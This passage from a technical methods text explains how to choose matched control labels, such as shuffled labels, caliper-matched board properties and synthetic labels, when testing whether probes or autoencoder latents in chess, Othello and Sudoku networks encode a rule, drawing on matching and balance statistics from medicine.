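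Activations from early in the chain recover the answer more often than later ones. A probe could therefore score well by estimating a token's position, meaning its place in the chain, and predicting the usual success rate there. Mehrafarin and Konstas test this with two controls:

- The origin control gives each position one random label, shared by every question, while preserving the overall success rate for that task and layer. This is Hewitt and Liang's control with positions in place of words.
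- The within-position control shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. If 30% of the activations at the fifth token recover the answer, 30% still carry that label after the shuffle, but it is random which questions they belong to.

The figures are averages over the 25 tasks.

| | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, real labels | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| AUROC, origin control | 0.615 | 0.599 |
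| Selectivity against origin control | 0.221 | 0.197 |
| AUROC, within-position control | 0.552 | 0.532 |
| Selectivity against within-position control | 0.284 | 0.263 |

The origin control shows that memorising an arbitrary label for each position could not have produced the whole score. On average it lowers the score more than the within-position control does, but it is the poorer match because its labels lack the real tendency for early activations to succeed. On one task about logical expressions, LLaMA's probe has an AUROC of 0.709. Subtracting each selectivity from that score gives control AUROCs of 0.609 for origin and 0.508 for within-position. Position hardly predicts success on that task, yet a probe can still learn arbitrary labels for positions fairly well.

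The within-position control keeps the real relation between position and success, so it rules out the explanation that the probe only predicts each position's success rate. Selectivity against this control is positive for all 25 tasks in both models. Against the origin control, the only negative value is −0.021, for Qwen on a causal judgement task where the probe is close to chance anyway (0.524).

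Correlates other than position remain untested. Some questions may be easier, so that the answer can be recovered from the activations throughout the chain. Shuffling the labels breaks the link between question and label, so a probe that recognised easy questions would keep its selectivity.

Other studies preserve different correlates. *Refit the Probe* (2026) moves whole sequences of labels from one input to another, which keeps the relation between label and position. On a bracket-matching task, the control probes stayed at the 24% accuracy that position alone allows, while probes on the real labels reached 100%. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) shuffles the semantic categories of words only among tokens of similar frequency, length and type. A control in the board game Hex shuffles the board instead of the labels.

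The same method can separate flanking from adjacency. In the opening position, 10 of the 60 empty squares are next to a white disc, and 4 of these 10 flank. The control shuffles the flanking labels among the 10 adjacent squares, and separately among the other 50. All four positive labels stay on adjacent squares, so an adjacency feature has the same AUROC of 0.95 after the shuffle, and its selectivity falls from 0.45 to zero. A perfect flanking feature scores 1 on the real labels and has a selectivity of at least 0.05, a small margin because the 50 easy squares dominate the AUROC. On the 10 adjacent squares alone, the flanking feature still scores 1, while adjacency scores 0.5.

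A feature for "either player could flank" would also pass, with an AUROC of 0.96 on all 60 squares and 0.67 on the adjacent ones. To control for it too, a researcher would have to shuffle only among squares that match on both properties. In this position that leaves one useful group, the eight squares where either player could flank, because every other group contains only negative labels. Controlling for each further correlate shrinks the groups again. Another approach is to keep the labels unshuffled and run the same test on real board properties that match the rule in frequency and correlation.

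## How controls are matched on frequency and correlation

A researcher who uses real board properties as controls tests the same feature on the rule label and on a property such as "an opposing queen stands within two squares of my king". The comparison is fair only if the two labels are about equally common and the correlations are suitable. The researcher measures every correlation with a target variable, which can be the rule label itself or an outcome such as the network's next move. The choice of target determines which correlations are suitable and so leads to different controls.

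### Matching on the rule label or on an outcome

Suppose a feature in a chess network seems to encode check. A player in check must get out of it immediately, so the rule label records whether the player to move is in check.

The feature may instead respond to something that usually accompanies check, such as a nearby queen. To test this, the researcher uses the rule label as the target. The rule's correlation with its own label is 1, which no control can equal, so the researcher uses as controls the strongest correlates that have about the same base rate. In the constructed example with 10,000 positions, the rule and its correlate had a phi of 0.6 and disagreed at 720 positions. With the same base rates and a phi of 0.9, they would disagree at only 180. A closer correlate makes the test harder to pass but leaves fewer positions to test.

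The feature may instead encode what the network is about to do. Players often answer a check by moving the king, so a feature for an upcoming king move would be active unusually often in check. Here the target is whether the network's next move is a king move, and the control is a property with the same base rate as check and the same phi with king moves. Pohle, Dimitriadis and Wermuth (2024), in *Measuring Dependence between Events*, point out that two base rates and phi determine the two-by-two table. A control matched on all three therefore predicts king moves with the same precision and recall as check does. A feature that encodes only the coming move will score the same on both labels, whereas a feature that encodes check should score higher on check.

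A property that passes one of these tests may still fail the other. It can predict king moves as well as check does yet be almost unrelated to check, and a feature that merely tracks nearby queens would then beat it easily. Conversely, the properties most strongly correlated with check may all fail to predict the network's next move.

### From a pool of properties to a fixed list

Apart from the target, the procedure is the same for both designs:

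1. Write a pool of board properties in code.
2. On a large set of games, measure each property's base rate, its phi with the target variable, and how the positions where it holds spread over move numbers. Do the same for the rule label.
3. Drop every property that entails the rule and every property that the rule entails.
4. Set a caliper (the largest difference allowed) for each measure and pair the rule with properties inside it. If the target is the rule label, phi needs no caliper: take the properties with the highest phi.
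5. Check the balance between the rule and its controls by standardized mean difference, which is the difference between two averages divided by their typical standard deviation.
6. Fix the list of controls before looking at the feature.

For chess, the pool can start with the 768 piece-placement properties that Karvonen and colleagues wrote. It should also contain combinations, because a single piece on a single square will rarely correlate strongly with a rule, and they expect some latents to respond to common configurations of pieces. The 768 properties form 294,528 pairs, which a computer can still check quickly. The researcher should measure phi again on fresh games after choosing the controls, as with a latent chosen from thousands. Karvonen and colleagues also take activations only from the token just before White's move, so "mine" and "yours" refer to the same sides in every position.

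Step 3 removes properties that are logically too close to the rule. "An opposing queen is giving check" entails check. It is one case of the rule, so using it as a control would remove part of the rule from the comparison. In the other direction, check entails "the opponent attacks at least one of my men", counting the king. Epidemiologists call a similar problem overmatching. *The curse of dimensionality*, a paper on childhood diarrhoea in western Kenya, describes matching on variables so closely tied to an exposure that nearly everyone in a matched set has the same exposure, which leaves little to compare.

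This step also rules out adjacency as a matched control for flanking in Othello. Every square that flanks is also adjacent, so if the two properties were equally common, they would be the same property. To separate them, the researcher has to look only at adjacent squares, as the shuffled-label control did.

The last step matters because a researcher who has already seen where a feature is active can unintentionally prefer controls that the feature happens not to follow. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) also fixes the criterion for judging its claim in advance. The study compares a trained autoencoder with a random one on 16 rows of results. Under its pre-registered rule, the claim in the title would stand only if the trained autoencoder was significantly ahead on at least 12 of them.

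### How base rate limits phi

A control with the wrong base rate cannot correlate strongly with the rule, however faithfully it accompanies it. Let the two base rates be $p$ and $q$, with $p < q$. Both properties can hold together at no more than a share $p$ of positions, because the rarer one holds nowhere else. Putting that maximum into the definition of phi gives

$$\phi \;\le\; \frac{p - pq}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)}} \;=\; \sqrt{\frac{p(1-q)}{q(1-p)}}$$

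For base rates of 0.10 and 0.30, the limit is $\sqrt{0.07/0.27}$, or about 0.51. *A Linear Relationship between Correlation and Cohen's Kappa for Binary Data* (2024) gives the same bound and credits it to Emrich and Piedmonte (1991). The table shows the bound for a rule that holds at 10% of positions.

| Base rate of the control | 2% | 5% | 10% | 12% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
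| Highest possible phi with the rule | 0.43 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.33 |

Phi reaches the limit exactly when every example with one property also has the other. For example, the phi of 0.60 between flanking and adjacency in the opening position of Othello is the highest that their base rates allow, because flanking entails adjacency. This provides a quick check for step 3. If a property's phi equals its limit, one cell in the two-by-two table is empty, and the property may entail the rule or follow from it. The cell may also be empty because the sample is small, so a researcher has to check the rules of the game to find out which explanation is right.

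Pohle and colleagues consider the limit a serious defect of phi. In their example, a smallpox epidemic in Leicester in 1892–93, 197 of 199 vaccinated patients recovered, compared with 139 of 158 unvaccinated ones. Phi between vaccination and recovery is only 0.23, which suggests a weak relation. They prefer measures such as Cole's coefficient, which is 0.83 here. For a positive correlation, Cole's coefficient equals phi divided by its highest possible value.

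For choosing controls, however, phi is the better measure. Pohle and colleagues describe it as measuring how close two events are to being equal, and a control should be a property that could be mistaken for the rule. Cole's coefficient between check and "the opponent attacks at least one of my men" is 1, even if the opponent attacks something in 60% of positions and gives check in 10%. A feature that encodes the attack property would then be active too often to be mistaken for a check detector.

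Negative correlations are limited too. Two properties that each hold at 10% of positions cannot have a phi below −0.11, even if they never occur together. A property that excludes the rule can therefore be a strong correlate only if it is very common. Its negation is then rare enough to be an ordinary candidate, so the pool should include negations.

The limit also makes some outcomes hard to use as targets. For example, Karvonen's chess network almost never castles kingside when it is illegal. Suppose that kingside castling is legal at 10% of positions and the network castles at 4%. Phi between the two is then about 0.61, close to the highest value that these base rates permit. A control that also holds at 10% of positions could match this phi only if it held at practically every position where the network castles. Most such properties are preconditions of castling, such as an empty square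 between king and rook, and step 3 removes those. A researcher would do better to pick another outcome.

### Choosing controls from a small pool

The figures in the next table are invented but consistent with the limits above. The rule label is check, and the outcome is a king move by the network, which happens at 20% of positions. The last column gives the average move number at which each property holds. The standard deviation is 12 moves in every row.

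| Property | Base rate | Phi with check | Phi with king move | Average move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I am in check (the rule label) | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 28 |
| An opposing queen is giving check | 0.04 | 0.61 | 0.23 | 28 |
| The opponent attacks at least one of my men | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 25 |
| An opposing queen stands within two squares of my king | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.17 | 29 |
| The opponent's last move ended within two squares of my king | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 27 |
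| My king has left its back rank | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.34 | 41 |
| Only kings and pawns remain | 0.09 | −0.06 | 0.37 | 48 |
| My king can capture something | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 29 |

The calipers, or maximum allowed differences, are 0.02 for base rate, 0.05 for phi with the outcome, and a standardized difference of 0.10 for move number. Entailment rules out the queen check and the attack on at least one man as controls.

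If the target is the rule label, the controls are the nearby queen and the nearby last move. They have the highest phi of the remaining properties, their base rates are within the caliper, and their average move numbers differ from the rule's by one move, or 0.08 standard deviations. Their phi is at most 0.45, so they make a weaker test than the constructed correlate, which has a phi of 0.6. A researcher might add combinations of properties to the pool to find a closer match.

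Neither qualifies if the target is the king move, because both predict king moves much less well than check does. Three other properties have a phi within 0.05 of the rule's 0.38. "My king has left its back rank" is three times too common. "Only kings and pawns remain" matches well on both base rate and phi, but it holds 20 moves later in the game than check on average, a standardized difference of 1.67. A feature that tracks move number could easily separate the two, and the researcher would mistake this for specificity to the rule. That leaves "my king can capture something" as the only control. Its phi with check is 0.12, so it could not replace the nearby queen in a test against correlates of the rule.

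### Synthetic controls

When the pool contains no suitable property, a researcher can manufacture a label with the right statistics. At each position, copy the rule label with probability $r$, and otherwise draw a random label that is "yes" with probability $p$, the rule's base rate. The synthetic label is "yes" at a share $rp + (1-r)p = p$ of positions, so its base rate is correct. It is "yes" together with the rule at a share $rp + (1-r)p^2$, which gives

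$$\phi = \frac{rp + (1-r)p^2 - p^2}{p(1-p)} = \frac{rp(1-p)}{p(1-p)} = r$$

With $p = 0.1$ and $r = 0.6$, the synthetic label overlaps with the rule, on average, exactly as much as the correlate did in the constructed example. Individual draws vary, so it is best to repeat the draw many times.

A synthetic control for an outcome only has to match how often the rule holds when the outcome occurs and when it doesn't. In the invented chess figures, check holds in about 33% of the positions where the network moves its king and about 4% of the others. A label drawn at random with those two probabilities has the same base rate as check and the same phi coefficient with king moves.

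Such a label cannot replace a real property, because no feature can follow its random part, and so a feature can correlate with the label only through the rule. A binary feature's phi with the synthetic label is therefore, on average, $r$ times its phi with the rule. For example, a feature that is active exactly when an opposing queen stands within two squares of the king has a phi of 0.45 with check, so its phi with a synthetic label that has $r = 0.45$ will be about 0.20. The feature follows check better than it follows this control, even though it encodes only whether the queen is near. Every feature with a positive correlation to the rule would pass the test this way.

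The synthetic label indicates how well a feature should do on a control if the feature carries no information about that control beyond what comes from the rule. Suppose another feature has a phi of 0.80 with check. On a synthetic label with $r = 0.45$, it should reach a phi of about 0.36. If it also reaches 0.36 on the real property "an opposing queen stands within two squares of my king", the correlation between that property and check is enough to explain the score. A phi of 0.60 would suggest that the feature partly encodes the queen's proximity itself.

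### Close matches and lost cases

A narrower caliper makes the matches closer but leaves more items unmatched. Medical statisticians have studied this trade-off when comparing treated and untreated patients, whom they often match on the propensity score, the probability that a patient with given characteristics receives the treatment. Austin (2010), in *Optimal caliper widths for propensity-score matching when estimating differences in means*, tried 50 widths on simulated sets of 10,000 patients. He recommends a caliper of 0.2 standard deviations of the score's log odds, which removed at least 98% of the bias in his simulations. The choice mattered much less when all the patients' characteristics were yes-or-no variables. That exception probably does not apply here, because the researcher matches board properties on their base rates and correlations, which are continuous even though the properties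 themselves are yes-or-no variables.

Log odds are also a good scale for matching base rates. The maximum phi between two properties is the square root of the ratio of the smaller odds to the larger, so a caliper of width $w$ on log odds guarantees that phi can reach at least $e^{-w/2}$, which is 0.90 for a width of 0.2. A fixed caliper of two percentage points gives no such guarantee. Phi can reach 0.96 between base rates of 50% and 52%, but only 0.57 between 1% and 3%.

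With small samples, the recommended caliper width may leave too many subjects unmatched. *Early Parenting Program as Intervention Strategy for Emotional Distress in First-Time Mothers* found that Austin's value would leave 26 and 25 subjects unmatched for two sets of characteristics. The study widened the caliper to 0.3, which reduced the losses to 15 and 24 but made the matches looser in both sets. A researcher with a single rule and a large pool of possible controls can choose a narrow caliper without losing subjects in this way, but may find that no control remains.

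A researcher studying many rules might want a different control for each. Othello, for example, has a legality label for each of the 60 squares outside the centre. The usual algorithm takes the items one at a time and gives each the closest control that is still free, so the result depends on the order. Maruo, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *Instability of estimation results based on caliper matching with propensity scores*, simulated studies with 100 to 400 patients and matched each dataset in 100 random orders. In the worst setting, the middle 95% of the estimated odds ratios typically spanned a range of 1.25. An analyst could therefore try several orders and report the most convenient result. Maruo and colleagues recommend fixing the order in advance, preferably from the lowest propensity score to the highest, or taking the median over many random orders. Letting several squares share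 a control would also avoid the problem, but the comparisons would no longer be independent.

A caliper limits each difference separately, but many small differences in the same direction can still add up. Austin (2009), in *Balance diagnostics for comparing the distribution of baseline covariates between treatment groups*, stresses that conclusions from matched samples are valid only if the groups really are similar after matching. The standardized mean difference measures this:

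$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2}{\sqrt{(s_1^2 + s_2^2)/2}}$$

Here $\bar{x}_1$ and $\bar{x}_2$ are the two groups' averages and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are their standard deviations. For move number, the groups are the positions where the rule holds and those where the control holds. For base rate in a study of many rules, the groups are the rules and their controls. There is no agreed threshold, but 0.10 is common and some researchers accept 0.25. *Electronic health record phenotype choice and real-world outcome estimates* compared three definitions of breast cancer in medical records. It set a threshold of 0.10 in advance and met it for all 13 characteristics.

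A significance test is a poor way to check balance because matching discards cases, and a smaller sample makes a difference of the same size less significant. The balance can therefore appear to improve even if the groups are no more alike than before. *A review of the use of propensity score diagnostics* examined 894 medical articles and found that about a fifth reported no balance check, while significance tests were the most common check among the rest.

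A control can also match the rule on average and still be a poor match. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* calibrated a random autoencoder to have about as many active latents per token as the trained one, and the means were close, at 122.6 and 127.8. But the random autoencoder's median was only 50, and 11% of its latents were never active in the calibration sample. Similarly, a control property can have the same average move number as the rule but hold mainly in the opening and the endgame, so step 2 records the spread over move numbers.

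### A caliper-matched comparison of latents

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, used caliper matching to test whether the latents that contribute most to an autoencoder's total activity are harder to interpret than the rest. The autoencoders were trained on language models, and the controls were other latents with similar firing rates. To score a latent, one language model describes what activates it, and a second uses the description to rank three pieces of text by how strongly they activate the latent. The score is the share of triples ranked correctly. It averaged 61.8% for the quarter of latents that contribute most and 64.1% for the others.

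The dominant latents also fire more often, which might explain the gap. Zhang and Wang therefore paired each one with the unused latent from the other three quarters that was closest in firing-rate rank within the same autoencoder. They repeated the matching with three calipers (maximum allowed differences in rank, in percentile points) and kept only autoencoders with at least ten pairs.

| Caliper | Pairs retained | Standardized difference in firing rate | Accuracy gap in points (95% interval) |
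|---|---|---|---|
| No matching | – | 0.715 | −1.59 (−2.30 to −0.89) |
| 5 points | 55.2% | 0.034 | −2.45 (−3.67 to −1.24) |
| 10 points | 69.6% | 0.080 | −2.07 (−3.07 to −1.07) |
| 20 points | 86.2% | 0.165 | −2.00 (−2.85 to −1.16) |

The tightest caliper almost eliminates the difference in firing rate but discards 45% of the dominant latents. The loosest keeps most of them but leaves an imbalance above the common threshold of 0.10. The 10-point caliper, which Zhang and Wang treat as primary, meets that threshold and keeps about 70% of the latents.

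The gap did not shrink under any caliper, so firing rate alone does not explain it. The matched estimates are slightly larger, but the intervals overlap and the samples differ. Matching discards latents with no close partner, presumably the ones that fire most often, so the tightest caliper provides the least evidence about them.

Zhang and Wang matched controls to the dominant latents only on firing rate, not on correlation with any target variable, so their study covers only the frequency half of the procedure. They note that the dominant latents may still differ from their controls in syntactic, positional or semantic content. Many studies of language models also choose control words by frequency alone.

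A frequency-matched control also changes how another result in the same paper should be interpreted. Some pairs of latents have nearly the same direction in activation space, which might mean that the autoencoder has split one concept between latents for different contexts. In 21.6% of these pairs, the two latents were active at largely separate positions, as expected if a concept had been split. Zhang and Wang then matched each pair with a pair from the same autoencoder that fired about as often but had dissimilar directions. In 80.0% of these control pairs, the latents were active at largely separate positions. Separate activity is therefore normal for two unrelated latents and is not, on its own, evidence of a split concept.

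Researchers can also control for frequency by weighting latents, which avoids discarding any. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) measures how reliably latents respond to text similar to the text that activates them, and finds that the average reliability falls as autoencoders get wider. Because wider autoencoders also have a different mix of firing rates, the study weights the latents so that the mix is the same at every width, and the average still falls. Weighting avoids the need to choose a caliper, but if one group has very few latents at some firing rate, those few get large weights and the average depends heavily on them.

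As of October 2026, no published board-game study appears to match control properties on both base rate and correlation with a target variable. One of the closest is *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022), which probes Hex-playing networks for human concepts and uses behavioural tests to connect those concepts to how the networks play. Cao and colleagues used one measure from step 2, balancing move numbers, in one of their Othello experiments. Most of what a chess study would need already exists, since Karvonen and colleagues have released their networks' autoencoders and the code for their board properties.

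## How a feature is scored against its matched controls

After finalizing the list of controls, a researcher scores the feature on the rule label and on every control, using the same metric and the same positions. A cut-off tuned to the rule puts the controls at a disadvantage, so each control should get its own best cut-off, unless the metric needs none, as with AUROC. The researcher can then rank the rule among its controls, check whether one correlate could explain the rule's score, look only at positions where the rule and a correlate disagree, or measure what the feature adds to a model that already includes all the alternatives.

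### Ranking the rule among its controls

Write $s(R)$ for the feature's score on the rule and $s(C_1), \dots, s(C_m)$ for its scores on $m$ controls. The simplest summary is the rule's lead over the average control:

$$D = s(R) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} s(C_j)$$

An average can hide one awkward control, so it helps to report the rule's rank as well. If $b$ controls score at least as high as the rule, the rank p-value is

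$$p = \frac{1+b}{m+1}$$

If a rule is no different from its $m$ controls, it is equally likely to take any of the $m+1$ places in the ranking, so it comes first with probability $1/(m+1)$. Reaching a p-value of 0.05 therefore takes at least 19 controls, and with exactly 19 the rule must rank first.

Suppose a feature has an F1 of 0.64 on the rule and averages 0.41 on 19 controls, with a score of 0.66 on one of them. It leads the control average by 0.23, but $p$ is 0.10 because one control scores higher than the rule. That control is the more useful finding, because it is the best available guess at what the feature follows.

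Using $b/m$ instead of $(b+1)/(m+1)$ is a common mistake that makes false positives more frequent, as Phipson and Smyth (2010) show in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*. With 20 controls, the chance that $b/m$ is at most 0.05 when there is no real effect is 2/21, or 9.5%. The problem is worst with many tests. In their example, a study tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 random shuffles each, and about 30 genes get a p-value of exactly zero even if no gene has any effect. No correction for multiple tests can change a p-value of zero. Similarly, if a researcher screened 8,192 latents against 99 controls each, the rule would rank first for about 82 of them by chance. The correct formula gives those latents a p-value of 0.01, which is far from significant after a correction for 8,192 tests.

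Phipson and Smyth's tests compare real data with random shuffles. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that the formula is exact for such tests under certain conditions, for instance when the shuffles all differ from each other and from the original data. That proof doesn't carry over to board properties, because nobody drew the rule at random from the pool. The p-value is a probability only to the extent that matching has made the rule interchangeable with its controls. Otherwise it only gives the rule's rank among them. Nineteen rewordings of "an opposing queen is near my king" would also produce a p-value of 0.05 if the rule outscored them all, but they would provide little more evidence than one control.

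Selecting the feature also biases the comparison. A latent chosen from thousands for its score on the rule will tend to score higher on the rule than on the controls, even in new games, because it was selected for the rule and not for the controls. A fairer procedure repeats the search for every control and compares the best latent for the rule with the best latent for each control. This comparison can show that the network has an unusually good latent for the rule, but not that the latent tracks the rule rather than some correlate.

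### How much a single correlate can explain

Let $R$ be the rule, $C$ a yes-or-no correlate and $F$ the feature's activity. If $F$ depends on $R$ only through $C$, the feature's score on the rule is predictable. This condition means that $F$ and $R$ are unrelated both among the positions where $C$ holds and among those where it does not.

1. Since $C$ has only two values, the averages of $F$ and $R$ each change by a fixed amount between positions without $C$ and positions with it. The changes are $\mathrm{cov}(F,C)/\mathrm{var}(C)$ and $\mathrm{cov}(C,R)/\mathrm{var}(C)$.
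2. $F$ and $R$ are unrelated within each group, so their covariance comes entirely from these two changes. It equals their product times $\mathrm{var}(C)$, which is $\mathrm{cov}(F,C)\,\mathrm{cov}(C,R)/\mathrm{var}(C)$.
3. Dividing by the standard deviations of $F$ and $R$ gives

$$\phi(F,R) = \phi(F,C)\,\phi(C,R)$$

No correlation is greater than 1, so the feature's phi with the rule cannot exceed the correlate's phi with the rule. The derivation does not require $F$ to be a yes-or-no variable, so this limit also holds for graded activity, with the ordinary correlation coefficient in place of phi.

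In the constructed example with 10,000 positions, the correlate has a phi of 0.6 with the rule. A feature that tracks the correlate with a phi of 0.8 should have a phi of 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 with the rule. The correlate alone cannot explain a measured value of 0.70. It also cannot fully explain a value of 0.55, which is below the ceiling of 0.6 but well above 0.48. Comparing the measured value with the product is therefore a stricter test than comparing it with the ceiling.

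The product rule is the two-link case of a known result about trees of yes-or-no variables. If each variable depends on the rest only through its neighbours, the correlation between any two is the product of the correlations along the path between them. *Latent tree models* (2017) and *Learning latent tree models with small query complexity* (2024) use this formula to reconstruct a tree from its correlations. Each extra link multiplies the correlation by a number no greater than 1, so a correlate of a correlate explains even less.

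The same equation explains why matching controls on an outcome works. If a feature encodes only whether the network is about to move its king, its phi with check, or with any control, equals its phi with king moves times the phi between king moves and that property. Matching makes the second phi equal for check and its controls. The rank test also makes most sense with outcome matching. When the target is the rule label, a feature that follows one of the controls will score highest on that control, and the average over the others hardly matters.

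The bound fails for correlates with more than two values. A feature and a rule that both hold only in the middlegame can be perfectly correlated with each other, while neither is correlated with move number. It also fails when a feature combines several correlates. Suppose that a rule holds at half of all positions and that three properties each agree with it 80% of the time, with independent errors. Each has a phi of 0.6 with the rule. A feature that is active when at least two of them hold agrees with the rule at a share of positions equal to

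$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.896$$

The feature's phi with the rule is 0.79, well above 0.6, although it contains no information beyond the three properties. A network could well learn a feature like this. A possible example is the output vector for A1 in the small OthelloGPT, which lines up with the directions for three facts about nearby squares. Adding "at least two of the three hold" to the pool of controls would restore the bound, but the researcher has to think of that combination first.

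### The ratio rule in a Sudoku study

Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, use a simpler criterion. Their network has 27 million parameters and refines its answer to a puzzle over up to 16 rounds. They trained an autoencoder with 2,048 latents on its activations and correlated each latent with a list of yes-or-no facts about a Sudoku cell, such as whether its digit is one of the puzzle's clues, whether the digit is correct, and whether it appears again in the same row, column or box. A latent counts as specific to one fact if

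$$|r_{\text{best}}| > 2\,|r_{\text{next}}|$$

where $r_{\text{best}}$ is its strongest correlation with any fact and $r_{\text{next}}$ the next strongest. No latent passed. For most of the leading latents the ratio was between 1.0 and 1.3. The latent with the strongest correlation had 0.41 for repeats in the box and 0.40 for another fact. The nearest to passing had 0.39 for clues and 0.21 for its runner-up, a ratio of about 1.9. Two further networks that they trained from scratch for comparison had no latent that passed either.

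Whether a latent meets this criterion depends heavily on which facts are listed. Under the product rule, a latent that follows only one fact correlates with a second fact in proportion to the phi between the two, so its ratio is 1 divided by that phi. It can pass only if every other fact on the list has a phi below 0.5 with its own. A perfect rule feature in the constructed example would have a ratio of 1/0.6, or 1.67, and fail. In Sudoku, a wrong digit that repeats in its row will often repeat in its column or box too. Rodrigues and Kang's linear probes for the three kinds of repeat point in almost the same direction, with an average cosine of 0.92 to 0.97, which suggests that the labels are closely related. A latent that tracks only repeats in the box might therefore fail, however accurately it tracked them. If the listed facts are unrelated, a latent that follows only a correlate of one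 of them could pass easily.

The low correlations are better evidence for Rodrigues and Kang's conclusion that the autoencoder did not separate the constraints, since no latent in their main analysis had a correlation above 0.41 with anything. But base rates partly explain these low correlations too. Of the 2,048 latents, 704 were never active and another 1,095 were active less than 0.1% of the time. A latent that rare cannot have a correlation above about 0.05 with a fact that holds for 30% of cells. Comparing $r_{\text{next}}$ with $r_{\text{best}}$ times the phi between the two facts would be a better criterion than a fixed factor of two.

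### Positions where the rule and the correlate disagree

Scores over all positions mix informative cases with uninformative ones. Only the discordant positions can separate a rule from a correlate, and the two-by-two table of the constructed example has 360 of each kind: 360 where only the rule holds and 360 where only the correlate holds. The comparison is

$$\Delta = P(F \text{ active} \mid R, \text{not } C) - P(F \text{ active} \mid C, \text{not } R)$$

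The score is 1 for a perfect rule feature and −1 for a perfect correlate feature. For graded activity, the researcher can instead compute the AUROC between the two groups.

The first two rows of the table show the two features from the constructed example that had identical scores for the rule. One follows the correlate, and the other follows the rule with random errors. The discordant positions distinguish them. The last two rows show features that combine the rule and the correlate.

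| Feature is active when | Rule only (of 360) | Correlate only (of 360) | Δ | F1 for the rule, all positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The correlate holds | 0 | 360 | −1.00 | 0.64 |
| The rule holds, with random errors | 230 | 14 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Either holds | 360 | 360 | 0 | 0.85 |
| Both hold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.78 |

The two combined features have the highest F1 in the table, although neither follows the rule on positions where the rule and the correlate disagree. One is active on all of these positions and the other on none, so each has a Δ of zero. A researcher should therefore report both counts along with Δ.

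Sometimes one of the groups is empty. In Othello, for example, every square that flanks is also adjacent, so the researcher can only compare adjacent squares that flank with adjacent squares that do not. When the board property correlates very closely with the rule, both groups are small.

When there are several controls, each has its own discordant positions, and a feature can pass against every control separately without following the rule. The "at least two of three" feature does this. Where the rule disagrees with one of the three properties, the other two usually agree with the rule, and so does the feature. It is active at 64% of the positions where the rule holds without the property and at 36% of those where the property holds without the rule, so its Δ is 0.28 against each property. The feature departs from the rule only where the rule holds but at least two of the properties do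 not, or where the rule does not hold but at least two of the properties do.

### What the feature adds to the alternatives

To deal with all the alternatives together, the researcher can fit a model that predicts the rule label from every property on the list, then add the feature and see how much the prediction improves. This is conditional probing, which Hewitt and colleagues define as

$$\mathrm{Perf}([B;\,x]) - \mathrm{Perf}([B;\,\mathbf{0}])$$

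Here $B$ is the baseline, in this case the values of all the alternative properties at a position, and $x$ is the activation vector. The square brackets mean that one probe receives both as input. A second probe receives $B$ with zeros in place of $x$, which keeps the two probes the same size. Perf measures performance on new data. To test a single latent, the researcher replaces $x$ with that latent's activity.

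A more common practice is to train one probe on the activations and another on the baseline, then subtract the second score from the first. Hewitt and colleagues point out that this penalises a representation for lacking what the baseline already has. A representation that recorded only the part of speech of ambiguous words would score below a plain list of words, since most words are not ambiguous, even though it would contain exactly the information the list lacks.

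The three properties that each agree with the rule 80% of the time make a good test case. Together they provide 0.59 of a possible 1 bit of information about the rule. The table compares the "at least two of three" feature with a rule feature that is wrong at a random 20% of positions.

| Feature | Phi with the rule | Bits on its own | Minus the bits of the three properties | Bits added to the three properties |
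|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least two of three hold | 0.79 | 0.52 | −0.08 | 0 |
| Rule, wrong 20% of the time | 0.60 | 0.28 | −0.32 | 0.10 |

Phi and simple subtraction both favour the feature that contains nothing new. Conditional probing reverses the order.

In Hewitt and colleagues' experiments, the baseline was each word's vector before the network had used any context. With subtraction, information about coarse parts of speech in ELMo fell from 0.20 bits in the first layer to 0.16 in the second. With conditional probing, it fell only from 0.22 to 0.20. Most of the apparent loss was therefore in information already available from the word alone. The correction was proportionally smaller for grammatical relations between words (0.99 to 0.81 with subtraction, 1.00 to 0.87 with conditional probing), and conditioning did not change the pattern for sentiment.

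The result depends on the type of probe. Hewitt and colleagues measure usable information, which is what a given family of probes can extract, and they treat the choice of family as a hypothesis about how the network stores the property. Suppose that, in a board game, $B$ contains the state of every square. A probe powerful enough to compute flanking would predict the rule perfectly from $B$, so even a flawless rule feature would add nothing. A linear probe cannot compute flanking from the squares, so any feature that combined a few squares in a useful way would improve its predictions, whether or not the combination was the rule. A sensible baseline is therefore a list of specific alternatives and their likely combinations, with a probe flexible enough to use them.

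### Matching compared with regression

Conditional probing leaves the activations unchanged. Brain researchers, who call probing "decoding", have the same problem with correlates and often use one of two other remedies. They discard cases until the correlate $C$ is no longer related to the target, or they keep every case and subtract the influence of $C$ from the measurements. To subtract it, they fit the regression $x_j = \beta_j C + \varepsilon$ for each measurement $x_j$ and replace $x_j$ with $x_j - \hat\beta_j C$.

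Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, tested both remedies on brain scans of 217 people. The classifier predicted a person's gender, and the correlate was brain size, which by itself predicted gender with an F1 of about 0.8. Removing the influence of brain size should have lowered the classifier's score somewhat, but not below chance.

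Discarding 46% of the people in one dataset and 40% in another did not lower the score, and in many of the analyses the score rose. The researchers attribute this to the discarded cases being harder to classify than the rest. In a simulated dataset that they picked because the effect was especially large, accuracy rose from 0.589 to 0.801. The classifier had been wrong about 75% of the discarded cases, compared with 20% of those kept.

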